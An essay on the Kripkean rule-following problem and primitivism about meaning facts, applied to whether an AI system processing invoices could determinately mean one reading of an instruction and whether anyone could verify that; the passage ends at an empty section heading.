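# Primitive meaning facts and AI: whether a machine could have them and whether anyone could verify it

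## The rule-following problem, applied to an instruction given to an AI

The rule-following problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of language and mind about what makes it true that a person means one thing rather than another by a word. The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on the later writings of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein had remarked that one can interpret a rule so that any course of action accords with it, in which case it is hard to see how a rule settles what to do. Kripke developed this remark into an argument that nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion he called "insane and intolerable". Philosophers often attribute the argument to a hybrid figure, "Kripkenstein", because Kripke did not present it as his own view, or quite as Wittgenstein's.

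A meaning fact is a fact about what someone or something means by an expression, or about the content of a thought or intention. Kripke argues that there are none. Most of his readers have looked for the mistaken step in his argument, but they disagree about where it is. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, judges the issues to be as unresolved as when Kripke first raised them. One answer, primitivism, is that meaning facts exist but nobody can explain them without mentioning meaning.

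The puzzle applies to machines with little change. People give AI systems instructions in ordinary words, check the results in some cases and rely on the system in the rest. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare a language model's finite training data to a speaker's finite past use of words.

### Plus and quus

If the rule is "add 2", then 12, 14, 16 correctly continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and 13, 19, 20 does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that meaning something by a word is similar, since someone who means blue by "blue" applies the word correctly to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. Intentions are similar too, because some actions carry an intention out and others do not.

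Now take a speaker, Jones, who has never added a number as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so for everyone there is some such figure.) She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. His suggestion is that by "+" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
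x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus is peculiar, but it is as well defined as addition, and the two give the same answer for every sum Jones has ever done. If she meant quus by "+" and wants to go on using the sign as before, then 5 is the right answer.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be right. It is right arithmetically because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is right as a reply to the question "68 + 57 = ?" only if Jones uses "+" to mean addition, which the sceptic disputes. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Kripke's other example is "tabair", which applies to any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or to a chair found there. If someone has never seen a table there, their past use of "table" fits both the meaning "table" and the meaning "tabair".

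Kripke concedes that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones makes it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. It has to establish that she meant addition rather than quus, and it has to show why she is justified in answering "125" rather than just guessing. The sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind and behaviour, and she may cite any kind of fact. He asks about her past meaning only because the two of them need words that mean something now in order to talk. If his argument succeeds for past meaning, it also succeeds for present meaning.

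Miller's *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* reduces the skeptical argument to two premises. The first is that if Jones means addition by "+", then some fact about her mental life, her behavioural dispositions or her social history constitutes her meaning it. The second is that no such fact does. Together they entail that she does not mean addition. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, though a primitivist will question the list of facts in the first.

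### Past use, inner instructions and dispositions

Kripke supports the second premise by ruling out candidate facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists at least ten from his book, including the workings of a calculating machine and a primitive state of meaning addition by "plus". The more ordinary candidates bear most directly on an instruction.

Jones's past answers to questions of the form "x + y" fit both plus and quus. She has answered a great many and has always given the sum, but all her numbers were below 57, where the two functions give the same result. Real adults have added far larger numbers, but the sceptic can raise the threshold above any number a speaker has added. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* sets out the puzzle with a passage from Kripke, which points out that a speaker has only ever given herself "a finite number of examples", while addition covers infinitely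 many cases.

Jones might reply that she didn't learn addition from examples alone, but also learned a method of counting out x marbles, counting out y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. That excludes quus if "count" means count. The sceptic now proposes that she meant "quount", an operation that gives the same result as counting unless the heap was made from two others, one of which held 57 marbles or more, in which case it gives 5. The column method taught in schools faces the same problem, since its symbols also need a meaning. Besides, as the lecture slides *Kripkenstein* (2009) point out, many people mean addition by "+" but could not state an algorithm for it. Thinking the instruction silently instead of saying it does not help either. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, reads Kripke as holding that a thought about how to use a sign can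 fix the sign's meaning only if the thought already has a definite content, and something must then have fixed that content.

The most popular reply appeals to dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, nobody asked Jones for 68 + 57 yesterday, but if anyone had, she would have said 125. This rules out quus as first defined. Besides complaining that a disposition concerns what Jones will say and not what she ought to say, Kripke has two main objections to the reply as a general answer.

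One is the finitude problem. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she took them in. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls such numbers inaccessible, and calls a function quus-like if it matches addition up to some inaccessible number and diverges after that. Jones's dispositions fit all of the infinitely many quus-like functions, because these functions agree in every case she could in fact be given and respond to. Shorthand such as exponents lets her write some enormous numbers, but there is still a largest one she can compute with. She also has to define the shorthand using terms whose meaning is already in question.

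Simon Blackburn answered that finite things can have unlimited dispositions. A glass would break if struck at any of endlessly many angles, and it would break even on Alpha Centauri, though no one could get it there. Boghossian replies that the glass can stay exactly as it is in all those situations, whereas Jones would have to become another kind of creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a Jones with a brain the size of the universe and notes that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, which is no reason to credit her with that talent now. Kripke adds that nobody knows what she would answer if someone did enlarge her brain. She might go mad or start to follow a quus-like rule. One could stipulate that the enlarged Jones carries out her present intentions, but the dispute is about what she intends by "+". Boghossian is more careful than Kripke here, since he says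 that ignorance of what she would answer shows only that nobody can yet assert that she would give the sum, not that she wouldn't.

The other objection is the error problem, which is that people have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry, and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We would naturally say that she means addition and has made a mistake. But if her dispositions fix what she means, she means some odd function without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer. To avoid this, the dispositionalist has to describe conditions in which people do not make mistakes, without mentioning what they mean. Kripke doubts that anyone can, because Smith may forget to carry even when she is well rested and in a quiet room. Boghossian adds that ideal conditions vary with the creature. Some creature might calculate best in noise and harsh light, and it would be strange to deny for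 that reason that it could mean addition.

Jared Warren has tried to repair the view. He proposes that Jones means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of situations where she is clear-headed, she has a stable tendency to give the sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she could still mean some other function and keep giving the wrong answers for it. That is a bizarre thing to believe about anyone, but the sceptic needs only that the facts about her dispositions do not rule it out.

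David Lewis proposed that we mean addition rather than quus because addition is the more natural function, and so more eligible to be meant. Boghossian replies that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and physical properties.

### Indeterminacy and underdetermination

Shakespeare had a blood type, but nobody knows what it was because the evidence underdetermines the answer. Hamlet's blood type is indeterminate, since the play does not give him one, and better evidence would not help.

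Kripke's sceptic concludes that what Jones means is indeterminate, though he argues by asking her how she knows what she means. Miller collects the passages in which Kripke states this conclusion, including the claim that even an omniscient being would find no fact that settles whether she means plus or quus. On this reading, which Miller defends as the standard one, the talk of knowledge is a dramatic device. The sceptic grants Jones access to every relevant fact, and her failure to find one that determines her meaning is meant to show that there is no such fact.

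Hannah Ginsborg reads the sceptic's argument differently. In her version, the sceptic first shows that Jones does not know that "125" is what she ought to say, given her earlier use. Anyone who means something by a word must know how to go on with it, so Jones means nothing. Ginsborg also questions why, on the standard reading, Jones's failure to justify a belief, even with all those facts before her, should show that there is no fact for the belief to be about. This objection has some force if the facts the sceptic provides are not all the facts there are. The omniscient being cannot tell whether Jones means plus or quus only if facts about meaning are left out of what it knows at the start.

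This is roughly where Boghossian locates the way out. He draws a weaker conclusion than Kripke's, that if naturalistic facts alone determine what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate. Someone sure that Jones means addition can therefore deny that naturalistic facts alone determine what people mean. That restores a fact about what Jones means, but it also introduces another kind of underdetermination, because everything other people can observe about her may still fit more than one hypothesis about what she means.

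### The invoice instruction

Suppose a company's bookkeeper tells the AI system that processes its invoices to "report the total of each day's invoices." About one daily batch in a hundred contains a credit note, which cancels all or part of an earlier bill and so counts as a negative amount. On reading A, which the bookkeeper intends, the total is the plain sum, credit notes included. On reading B, the total leaves credit notes out. Reading C is quus-like. It gives the same total as A unless a batch contains a number too long for any system to process, in which case it gives 5.

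| Batch | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 250 | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| 400, 250 and a credit note for 50 | 600 | 650 | 600 |
| A batch of ordinary invoices, one with a number too long for any system to process | the sum | the sum | 5 |

Suppose the system has handled sixty batches, none with a credit note. If credit notes turn up at random, the chance of this is about 55 per cent. The sixty correct totals then fit all three readings equally well, which repeats the argument from past use.

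Anyone who thinks of sense B can easily test the system's behavior by putting a credit note in a test batch and seeing whether it reports 600 or 650. The result is less clear evidence of meaning. If the system reports 650, it may have taken the instruction in sense B and carried it out correctly, or taken it in sense A and made a mistake, as Smith did with her carrying. The bookkeeper can also add "count credit notes as negative amounts" to the instruction. That will probably get her the right totals, but each added word has rival readings of its own.

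Neither measure helps against C. A computer can handle much longer numbers than Jones can, but its memory and running time are finite, so some numbers are inaccessible to it too. C differs from A only for numbers that no existing system can reach, so no test batch could contain a case that separates them. C will therefore never lose the company money, but it is still useful as an example because it holds conduct fixed. A system that means C will report the same totals as one that means A, so if the two differ, they differ only in meaning.

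The sceptic could challenge the bookkeeper in the same way. Boghossian has pointed out that the sceptical arguments rely only on features of content, not on what kind of thing has it, so they apply to people and machines alike. We assume, as everyone in the office does, that the bookkeeper means A, because otherwise there is nothing for the system to understand or misunderstand. But whatever answers the sceptic in her case may not be available to the system.

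So there are two questions about the system. Could it be in a state of meaning A, rather than B, C, or nothing at all? And if it were, could anyone find out? The second question arises only if the answer to the first is yes. Even then it would remain open, because the system might mean exactly what the bookkeeper meant without her having any way to tell.

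## What it means for a meaning fact to be primitive

Kripke's sceptic asks which fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition by "+". A primitivist answers that it is the fact that she means addition. On this view, her meaning addition does not consist in her past answers, her dispositions, the state of her brain, or all of these together. Whether this answers the sceptic or refuses to answer depends on what "primitive" means, and philosophers have used the word for at least three claims.

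The weakest form of primitivism is unanalysability, the view that the concept of meaning has no definition in other terms, so nobody could deduce what a person means from non-semantic facts by reflection alone. (A non-semantic fact is one that does not concern the meaning of words or the content of thoughts, such as a fact about sounds, brain cells or circuits.) Supervening primitivism adds that no scientific discovery could reduce meaning facts to non-semantic ones either. It still holds that meaning supervenes on the non-semantic facts, which means that any two cases alike in every non-semantic respect must also be alike in meaning. Independent primitivism agrees that meaning facts are irreducible but denies that they supervene, so two perfect non-semantic duplicates could differ in what they mean.

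### Soames on two senses of "determine"

The philosopher Scott Soames argued in 1997 that Kripke's argument seems to work only because "determine" changes its sense along the way. Boghossian sets out Soames's reconstruction, which puts the primitivist's option in the open. Applied to Jones, it has three premises:

1. If Jones meant addition by "+", then either non-semantic facts determined that she did, or it was a primitive fact that they did not determine.
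2. Non-semantic facts did not determine it.
3. It was not a primitive fact.

It follows that there was no fact that she meant addition. This conclusion seems worse than implausible to Soames, because anyone who argues that no words mean anything has to use words to do it.

In one sense of "determine," facts determine what Jones means if someone who knew them could deduce it by reasoning alone. Soames agrees that Kripke has made premise 2 plausible in this sense. But a "primitive" fact is then only a fact without an analysis, and Kripke has given no reason to think that no such facts exist, so premise 3 has no support. In another sense, facts determine what Jones means if she could not have meant something else while those facts stayed the same, whether or not anyone could deduce what she means. For example, the fact that a glass contains H2O guarantees that it contains water, though people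 needed chemistry to find this out. Premise 3 is more plausible in this sense, because it is hard to believe in a fact that nothing else guarantees. But premise 2 now lacks support, since Kripke has not ruled out that non-semantic facts guarantee meaning in a way that we cannot deduce.

Soames's way out requires only that meaning be unanalysable. The state of meaning addition could still be some complicated natural state, just as water turned out to be H2O. Boghossian gives a parallel from ethics, where a utilitarian can deny that "good" means "produces the greatest happiness" and still hold that producing the greatest happiness is what makes an act good. A strict primitivist denies that meaning has any such underlying nature, and so needs more than Soames provides.

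### Two copies of one model

Suppose the bookkeeper's company has two branches and installs a copy of the same AI model in each. The copies have the same weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They run on identical computers, receive the same batches and report the same totals. Suppose also that the first copy takes "report the total of each day's invoices" in sense A, the plain sum with credit notes included. Does the second copy have to take it the same way?

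That meaning is unanalysable does not settle whether two copies can differ in what they mean. If meaning A turns out to be a particular physical or functional state, then both copies mean A or neither does. But someone can accept that meaning is unanalysable and doubt that there is any such state.

A supervening primitivist holds that two copies of a machine must mean the same thing by their words, provided that everything around the copies is alike as well. Gasparri (2021), in *Semantic Supervenience*, defines supervenience over whole possible worlds, so that two worlds with the same non-semantic properties in the same places also have the same semantic properties in the same places. He does not define it over single speakers or machines, because what a word means can depend on things outside whoever uses it. The meaning of "iron", for example, may depend partly on the atomic structure of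 the metal that people have been calling iron. Similarly, if the copies are in two branches of a company and the accountants at the second have always used "total" for a figure that leaves out credit notes, the copies might differ in meaning, and a supervening primitivist can accept this. Two copies in two offices are therefore not strictly perfect duplicates, and the proper test case is one system in two possible worlds that match in every non-semantic detail, including the bookkeeper and the history of the word "total".

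Independent primitivism allows a difference even then. The duplicate could mean C, which gives 5 when a batch contains a number too long for any system to process, or it could mean nothing. The claim by itself also sets no limit on the difference. The duplicate could mean B, which excludes credit notes, and still report the totals that A requires because of a mistake it makes every time. Gasparri draws a similar consequence for whole languages, that there could be a particle-by-particle replica of our world in which "water" refers to Easter eggs. Anyone who defends independence needs to explain why meaning and use match as well as they do.

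Child (2019), in *Meaning, Use, and Supervenience*, defends a view he attributes to Wittgenstein: meaning is irreducible, but it cannot vary unless non-semantic facts vary too. He discusses a passage in which one chimpanzee scratches a simple figure in the earth and another scratches a row of the same figures. If this happens once, the first has not given a rule and the second is not following one, whatever is going on in their minds. If there were also teaching, imitation, failed attempts, reward and punishment, we would probably say that one was writing down rules and the other was following them. The list is informative about what following a rule depends on, but Child does not offer it as a definition, because treating an action as a failed attempt already involves the idea of a rule. He concludes that meaning facts depend on non-semantic facts as a whole, and that no single meaning fact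 is paired with a single disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the denial of supervenience as optional for non-reductionists. They share the conviction that attempts to explain meaning in more basic terms are hopeless or confused.

### Kripke's two complaints

Kripke considered primitivism only briefly, as the idea that meaning addition is a state of its own kind, unlike a headache or a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two of his complaints. He called the move desperate because it leaves the nature of the state "completely mysterious" and, in particular, does not explain how Jones can be confident that she is in the state now. He also saw a logical difficulty, since Jones's mind is finite and he could not see how any finite state could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

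Colin McGinn replied that the sceptic assumes, without saying so or defending it, that talk of meaning must reduce to talk of something else. He added that Kripke himself is content with a non-reductive view of meaning in other work. McGinn seems to have overlooked the passage with the two complaints, which does defend the assumption, though thinly. Boghossian replied that a charge of mystery is not enough. Kripke would need to show that meaning properties are inherently queer, as some philosophers have tried to show for moral properties, and he does not.

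These replies shift the burden of proof, but the state remains just as mysterious. It can be reasonable to accept a property that has no explanation. Physicists do not explain electric charge in terms of something else, but they can describe in detail how it behaves and how to measure it. Nobody has yet given a comparable description of meaning.

The logical difficulty has a more direct answer. A sign is open to interpretation because it is distinct from its meaning. But the state of meaning addition, if there is one, needs no interpretation to connect it with addition, since someone who meant quus would be in a different state. This does not explain how the state guides Jones when she answers a new question. Boghossian, who is otherwise sympathetic to non-reductionism, later argued that the view leads to a regress here. He argued that to act on a rule, Jones must infer what it requires in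 the present case, and making an inference is itself following a rule. Miller denies that any such inference has to come between accepting a rule and applying it.

Boghossian also limits primitive status to the contents of thoughts, and finds it implausible that the meanings of words are irreducible. If he is right, a primitive meaning fact about the invoice system would have to concern something like a thought behind the text it prints, if the system has any, rather than the text itself.

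### Finitude and supervenience

Soames's diagnosis allows someone to reject both scepticism and primitivism by holding that the non-semantic facts guarantee what Jones means, even though nobody could deduce it from them. Boghossian argues against this position in his 2015 chapter. He agrees with Soames that Kripke failed to distinguish reduction from supervenience, but he argues that a repaired version of the finitude problem threatens both.

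He starts with dispositions and considers four ways meaning might depend on them. First, "Jones means addition" might be synonymous with some statement about her dispositions. Second, even if no such statement is synonymous, meaning addition might be the same property as having certain dispositions, and people might know this by reflection. Third, the properties might be the same, but people might know this only by discovery. Fourth, meaning might merely supervene on dispositions, so that nobody could differ from Jones in meaning without also differing in some disposition.

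The error problem counts against synonymy and identity, since both would require conditions in which no adder could make a mistake. Boghossian also thinks that what Jones means explains her dispositions, which it could not do if it were identical to them. Neither objection applies to supervenience, which requires only that Jones could not mean something different while having all the same dispositions, including her dispositions to make mistakes.

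The problem of finitude is harder to solve. Jones has no disposition to answer sums that involve inaccessible numbers, and her other dispositions fit addition and the quus-like functions equally well. Boghossian concludes that if she does mean addition, some further fact makes it so, and her meaning does not even supervene on her dispositions.

C. B. Martin and John Heil denied that Jones lacks the disposition to add numbers of any length. A thing can have a disposition even if something prevents it from showing it. If a sorcerer stands ready to make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anyone drops it, the glass is still fragile, though it would not break. In the same way, Jones might be disposed to add numbers of any length even though she won't live long enough to add very long ones. Boghossian agrees with Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird that the comparison fails, because the sorcerer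 is outside the glass, whereas the limits on what Jones can take in belong to her own cognitive powers.

The argument has a more serious gap. Even if Jones's dispositions fit both kinds of function, it doesn't follow that some further fact must settle what she means. Supervenience requires only that anyone with those dispositions means addition, not that anyone can understand how the dispositions favour it. Paul Horwich has urged that explanations have to stop somewhere, and they might stop here. Boghossian accepts that explanations stop but says that a claim of this kind can still be plainly wrong. He uses an example from Stephen Schiffer, in which a photographer says "Stand over there!" On Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, her words pick out a region with an exact boundary, and her psychology and surroundings determine which region it is, though she can't know where the boundary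 runs. Schiffer objects that nothing about her could select that boundary over a very slightly different one. Boghossian thinks that Jones's dispositions are just as incapable of selecting addition. The comparison is a good one, but it won't persuade anyone who, like Williamson, accepts the exact boundary.

Boghossian has a further argument that relies less on this intuition. Suppose that Jones's dispositions make it the case that she means addition. Then anyone with the same dispositions over accessible sums also means addition, so a person who means quus must have different dispositions. Since all human beings face the same kind of limits, the difference can only concern accessible sums. But addition and quus agree over those sums, so to mean quus, a person would have to be disposed to give answers that are wrong by the standard of quus. That requirement is absurd, so no human being could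 mean quus.

This conclusion applies only to signs that a speaker uses without defining them, since anyone can introduce "quus" by a definition, as Kripke did. It is still a peculiar result, because no human being could mean quus by an undefined sign, even though Jones's dispositions fit quus as well as they fit addition.

The argument also applies to machines, with an adjustment. A computer with enough memory could be disposed to answer 5 to sums too large for any human to take in, so its dispositions could differ from an adder's in just the way quus requires. But the computer has its own limit, and other quus-like functions differ from addition only beyond it. If dispositions determine meaning, no finite system could mean a function that differs from addition only beyond that system's limit. Reading C of the invoice instruction is such a function. A defender of supervenience can accept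 that no system could mean C, and might even welcome it, but must then also accept a necessity that nobody can explain.

Perhaps dispositions are too narrow a basis. Boghossian therefore goes through the other natural facts that Soames suggested:

- Jones is also disposed to check her work and to seek agreement with other people. But she has no more disposition to check an inaccessible sum than to answer one.
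- Her brain states carry out her uses of "+", and he does not see what else they could contribute here.
- Her causal history might help to explain what "water" refers to, but addition is an abstract object and has no causes or effects.
- Other speakers can settle what a layman means by a technical term, because he defers to the experts. With "+", however, the experts are finite as well.

Boghossian also returns to David Lewis's proposal that addition is more natural than quus. One could define "natural" as whatever makes Jones mean addition. Boghossian compares this to an old problem about knowledge. A belief can be true and justified and still fall short of knowledge, and nobody would think that calling the missing condition "q" solves the problem.

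Boghossian leaves open whether his argument covers empirical terms such as "dog", although he notes that these also apply to more things than any finite list could include, since "dog" applies to every possible dog and to nothing else. The argument applies directly to "total" in the invoice instruction because "total" is an arithmetical term.

Boghossian argued in his 1989 survey that meaning is real and irreducible. He later concluded only that meaning is either irreducible or indeterminate. Someone who is surer that natural facts determine everything than that Jones determinately means addition can accept the later argument and conclude that what Jones means is indeterminate.

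The indeterminacy that follows from finitude alone is also less drastic than Kripke's conclusion that nobody means anything. It concerns only readings that agree in every accessible case, as A and C do. A single credit note separates A from B, so as far as the finitude argument shows, the system's dispositions could still settle that it means A rather than B. But even this limited indeterminacy can affect whether what people say is true. "Adding 1 to a number always gives a larger number" is true if "adding" means addition and false if it means a quus-like function. If it is indeterminate which of these people mean, it is also indeterminate whether they say something true when they teach this to children.

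Boghossian's conclusion also does not entail independent primitivism, because his argument concerns only natural facts, by which he means physical and functional ones. Even if Jones determinately means addition and natural facts do not guarantee it, some other kind of non-semantic fact might, and then her perfect duplicates would mean addition too. Kripke looked beyond natural facts, to experiences and abstract senses, and found no candidate. That is a reason for pessimism about finding one, but not a proof that none exists.

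### Ghosts, magic words and twins

Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor attacked supervenience directly in their 2012 paper "Semantic Sovereignty". They described pairs of worlds that, they argued, differ in meaning but are alike in every non-semantic respect. Gasparri and Child have each replied to them.

In one case, a world contains everything ours does, plus some ghosts that have beliefs and desires but no significant non-semantic properties. The ghosts' thoughts add semantic facts without changing any non-semantic ones. Both critics answer that this assumes what it should prove, because only someone who already believes that content can exist without a non-semantic basis will agree that such ghosts are possible. Gasparri imagines a person who tries to refute physicalism by describing a copy of his kitchen sink that lives in perpetual bliss. The description contains no obvious contradiction,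 but it should not persuade a physicalist. This objection seems right, but it shows only that the ghosts are no argument against supervenience, not that they are impossible.

Another case involves two worlds where nobody has ever spoken the word "cat" aloud. They are identical except that in one of them, anyone who said the word and referred to cats would turn the listener into a unicorn. Kearns and Magidor count this as a purely semantic difference, because the effect depends on the word's meaning and not just its sound. Child disagrees, arguing that in these worlds, making the sound "cat" in the right setting counts as referring to cats, so the worlds differ in what would happen if someone made that sound in that setting. That is a difference in dispositions, which can be described without mentioning meaning. It needs no deeper physical explanation, since Child allows that some dispositions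 may be fundamental.

This reply to the magic case is effective, but only because the two worlds differ in what would happen. Boghossian's duplicates would respond identically to any batch they were given, even if one means A and the other means C, so Child can't point to a disposition, fundamental or otherwise, that distinguishes them. Child says he is leaving aside the more general arguments, from Kripke and others, that use does not determine meaning. His basis does include facts about naturalness, if there are any, and a good deal may depend on whether those facts can do what Boghossian says they can't.

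The remaining case involves haecceities, which some philosophers believe in. These are properties, such as being identical to Socrates, that belong to one individual and do not follow from any description of what that individual is like. Suppose another world has all the same qualities as ours but contains, in place of a man called Jack, a twin who resembles him in every quality but is not him. "Jack" refers to Jack in our world and to the twin in the other, so the reference differs although the qualities do not. Gasparri replies that the worlds also differ in a non-semantic respect, because they contain different men. If that difference explains the change in reference, it belongs among the facts on which meaning depends.

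In *Semantic Supervenience and Haecceities*, Anandi Hattiangadi makes this reply one side of a dilemma, which assumes that there are haecceities. If the facts on which meaning depends are purely qualitative, Jack and his twin show that supervenience is false. If those facts include every non-semantic haecceity, supervenience becomes trivial. One of Gasparri's own arguments suggests how. He reasons that two worlds with the same particles, laws, history and haecceities would be the same world, which cannot differ from itself in meaning. But a world cannot differ from itself in any respect, so if supervenience amounts only to this, it is true but gives no information about meaning in particular.

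Even if Hattiangadi is right, the failure she identifies is mild for the invoice system. Two copies in worlds with different but indistinguishable bookkeepers would refer to different people by "the bookkeeper", but nobody would conclude that either copy had misunderstood its instructions. The twins show that what a name refers to can depend on who exists, but they give no reason to think that a duplicate could mean C instead of A. Hattiangadi's own view goes well beyond the dilemma. *Meaning and Intentionality are as Fundamental as the Laws of Physics*, a Stockholm University interview with her, describes a book she was then writing, in which she argues for the claim in the interview's title.

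### The case for supervenience, and what it implies about evidence

Gasparri also argues for supervenience from the control people have over their language. If all English speakers met and voted to exchange the meanings of "wombat" and "platypus", then revised the dictionaries and kept to the decision, the meanings would surely change. But if supervenience is false, there are worlds with the same vote and the same later use in which "wombat" still refers to wombats. Gasparri asks how we could be sure that ours isn't one of them.

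An independent primitivist might answer that laws connect use with meaning in our world, though these laws could have been different. Gasparri anticipates this kind of reply. He says that a world's laws are among its non-semantic properties, so a duplicate world has the same laws and the problem returns. This is convincing for the laws of physics, but a law connecting use with meaning would itself mention meaning, so it is not obvious that a non-semantic duplicate would have to share it.

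Gasparri's argument from knowledge matters most for anyone who wants to test an AI system. He imagines Zenglish, a language that sounds exactly like English but whose words mean nothing. Its speakers behave as we do, and they wrongly say that "triangle" refers to triangles. Gasparri also proposes a principle he calls the Access Rule, under which someone who knew all the non-semantic facts about a world and reasoned perfectly could come to know the semantic facts as well. If there could be a world of Zenglish speakers that matches ours in every non-semantic fact, the rule fails, because the perfect reasoner would have the same premises in both worlds but would need to reach opposite conclusions. He argues that without something like the rule, we cannot explain how children learn what words mean from what they observe, or how we know that we are not speaking Zenglish.

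How much this proves depends on what counts as reasoning. If the rule requires strict deduction, supervenience is not enough to satisfy it, because a supervening primitivist holds that the non-semantic facts guarantee what Jones means but that nobody could deduce it from them. If the rule allows inference from good but inconclusive evidence, which is how children presumably learn, then independence does not clearly rule out knowledge. A detective can know from fingerprints who committed a burglary, even if a detective in another town reasons the same way from planted fingerprints and gets it wrong. The possibility of Zenglish would show that our evidence about meaning is fallible, but showing that the evidence is worthless would take a further argument.

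| Claim | Could perfect duplicates differ in meaning? | What it leaves open about evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanalysability | The claim does not say. | Whether researchers could discover that meaning something is a certain physical or functional state, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. If they did, finding the state in an AI system would show what the system means. |
| Supervening primitivism | No, as long as their surroundings match too. | How anyone could establish what the first system means. Once they had, the result would hold for its perfect duplicates, but it is unclear how far it would extend to systems that are only similar. |
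| Independent primitivism | Yes. | Whether meaning follows use regularly enough in the actual world for behaviour and internal workings to make one reading probable. Even a complete non-semantic description would not exclude every rival. |

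## Whether a machine's workings fix what it computes

Kripke considered and rejected the reply to his sceptic that a machine's workings settle which function it computes. The pocket calculator makes this reply attractive. Nobody seriously wonders whether it computes addition or quus, because engineers built it to add and can point to the circuits that do the adding. If its workings settle which function it computes, then perhaps Jones's brain settles what she means by "+", and the invoice system's circuits and weights settle what it means by "total".

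### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke's book discusses machines in a few pages and a long footnote. He said more in lectures in 1984, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains the argument from a transcript of one of them. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. He was mainly concerned with the version in which the mind is to the brain as a program is to the computer that runs it.

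The word "machine" can refer to a program or to a physical object, and Kripke argues that neither answers the sceptic. A program is abstract, covers infinitely many inputs and cannot wear out. But to answer the sceptic by naming a program, one has to say which program Jones or the calculator is running, and that is what the sceptic asked in the first place. A printed copy of the program doesn't help, because its symbols can also have quus-like readings.

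A physical machine is finite and eventually breaks. Its limits depend partly on the task. Kripke explained that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add but cannot multiply. If it adds column by column from the right, it has to store only the digit it carries, whereas multiplying longer numbers takes more storage. So a small adder could in principle handle numbers of any length, if someone kept feeding it digits. But no real adder would last long enough, because its gears would slip or its wires would melt, and it would then give wrong answers or none.

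Kripke rejects the natural response that the adder would always give the sum if it did not malfunction. Burgess regards Kripke's answer as the most important point in the lecture. Malfunctioning is not a physical property like mass or temperature, because a thing malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not settle what anything is supposed to do. Physical facts can settle whether a machine departs from a particular program. If a calculator answers 5 to 68 + 57, it departs from the program for addition and conforms to the program for quus. Anyone who calls this a malfunction has already taken addition as the standard.

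In practice the designer decides what counts as a malfunction. Kripke points out, in a passage that Boghossian quotes, that a programmer might deliberately use the fact that wires melt or gears slip. The same machine would be failing by Kripke's standard but working perfectly by the programmer's. A fuse, for example, is a piece of wire that is supposed to melt. Burgess suggests that people overlook the designer's role because the computers they deal with did not, in Kripke's phrase, just fall from the sky.

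### Stabler's wire

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that the standard account of computation needs only a minor addition to escape Kripke's criticism. His example is a straight piece of wire. The number of electrical pulses that come out at one end equals the number that go in at the other, so the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. If the wire breaks down after the fifty-seventh pulse, someone could claim that it was computing a different function all along, one that returns numbers up to 57 and gives 5 for anything larger. Stabler answers that it was not, because if the wire had remained a simple conductor, it would have transmitted the fifty-eighth pulse too. On his account, a system computes a function if it would give the right value for any input, provided that its normal operating conditions lasted long enough.

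Boghossian agrees that claims about what a device computes rest on conditions of this kind, but he objects that nothing in the wire makes those conditions the normal ones. One could equally treat it as normal for the wire to conduct 57 pulses and then stop. By that standard, the wire computes a function he calls Bent, which returns numbers below 58 unchanged and returns 0 for the rest. A wire that transmitted a 58th pulse would be malfunctioning. The designer's intentions determine, at least in part, which conditions are normal. Boghossian concludes that Stabler ends up agreeing with Kripke, whom he set out to criticise.

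This is a little quick, because physicists have independent reasons to recognise conducting electricity as a property and none to recognise conducting exactly fifty-seven pulses. The choice is therefore not just a matter of taste. David Lewis's proposal about natural functions extends this point, and Burgess compares it to cutting a diamond. The cutter's taps are feeble and imprecise, but the stone splits along one of its own planes, and a machine's limited behaviour might select one function in the same way. Burgess says he can answer this only with an incredulous stare. The fuse raises a more specific problem, because melting at a certain current is as genuine a physical property as conducting, and the same piece of wire has both. Physics may exclude contrived conditions, but it does not determine whether a wire that melts has failed or worked as it should.

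Martin and Heil, who denied that Jones's dispositions run out, also suggested separating her mastery of the rule from her ability to take in numbers. Boghossian explains the idea with a Turing machine, which has a tape that stores symbols, a head that reads and writes them, and a table of rules. The table alone determines which function the machine computes, and a longer tape would not change the table. Likewise, if a brain or a computer has a separate part that does the adding, its limited memory may be irrelevant to which function it computes. Boghossian answers that the adding part is also a physical thing that will eventually sputter and stop, so it is as hard to say which rule it embodies as to say what the whole machine computes. He seems to be right, although the suggestion does make limited memory look like a less serious obstacle. The adding part would still wear out, which again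 raises the question of what counts as a malfunction.

### Original and derived meaning

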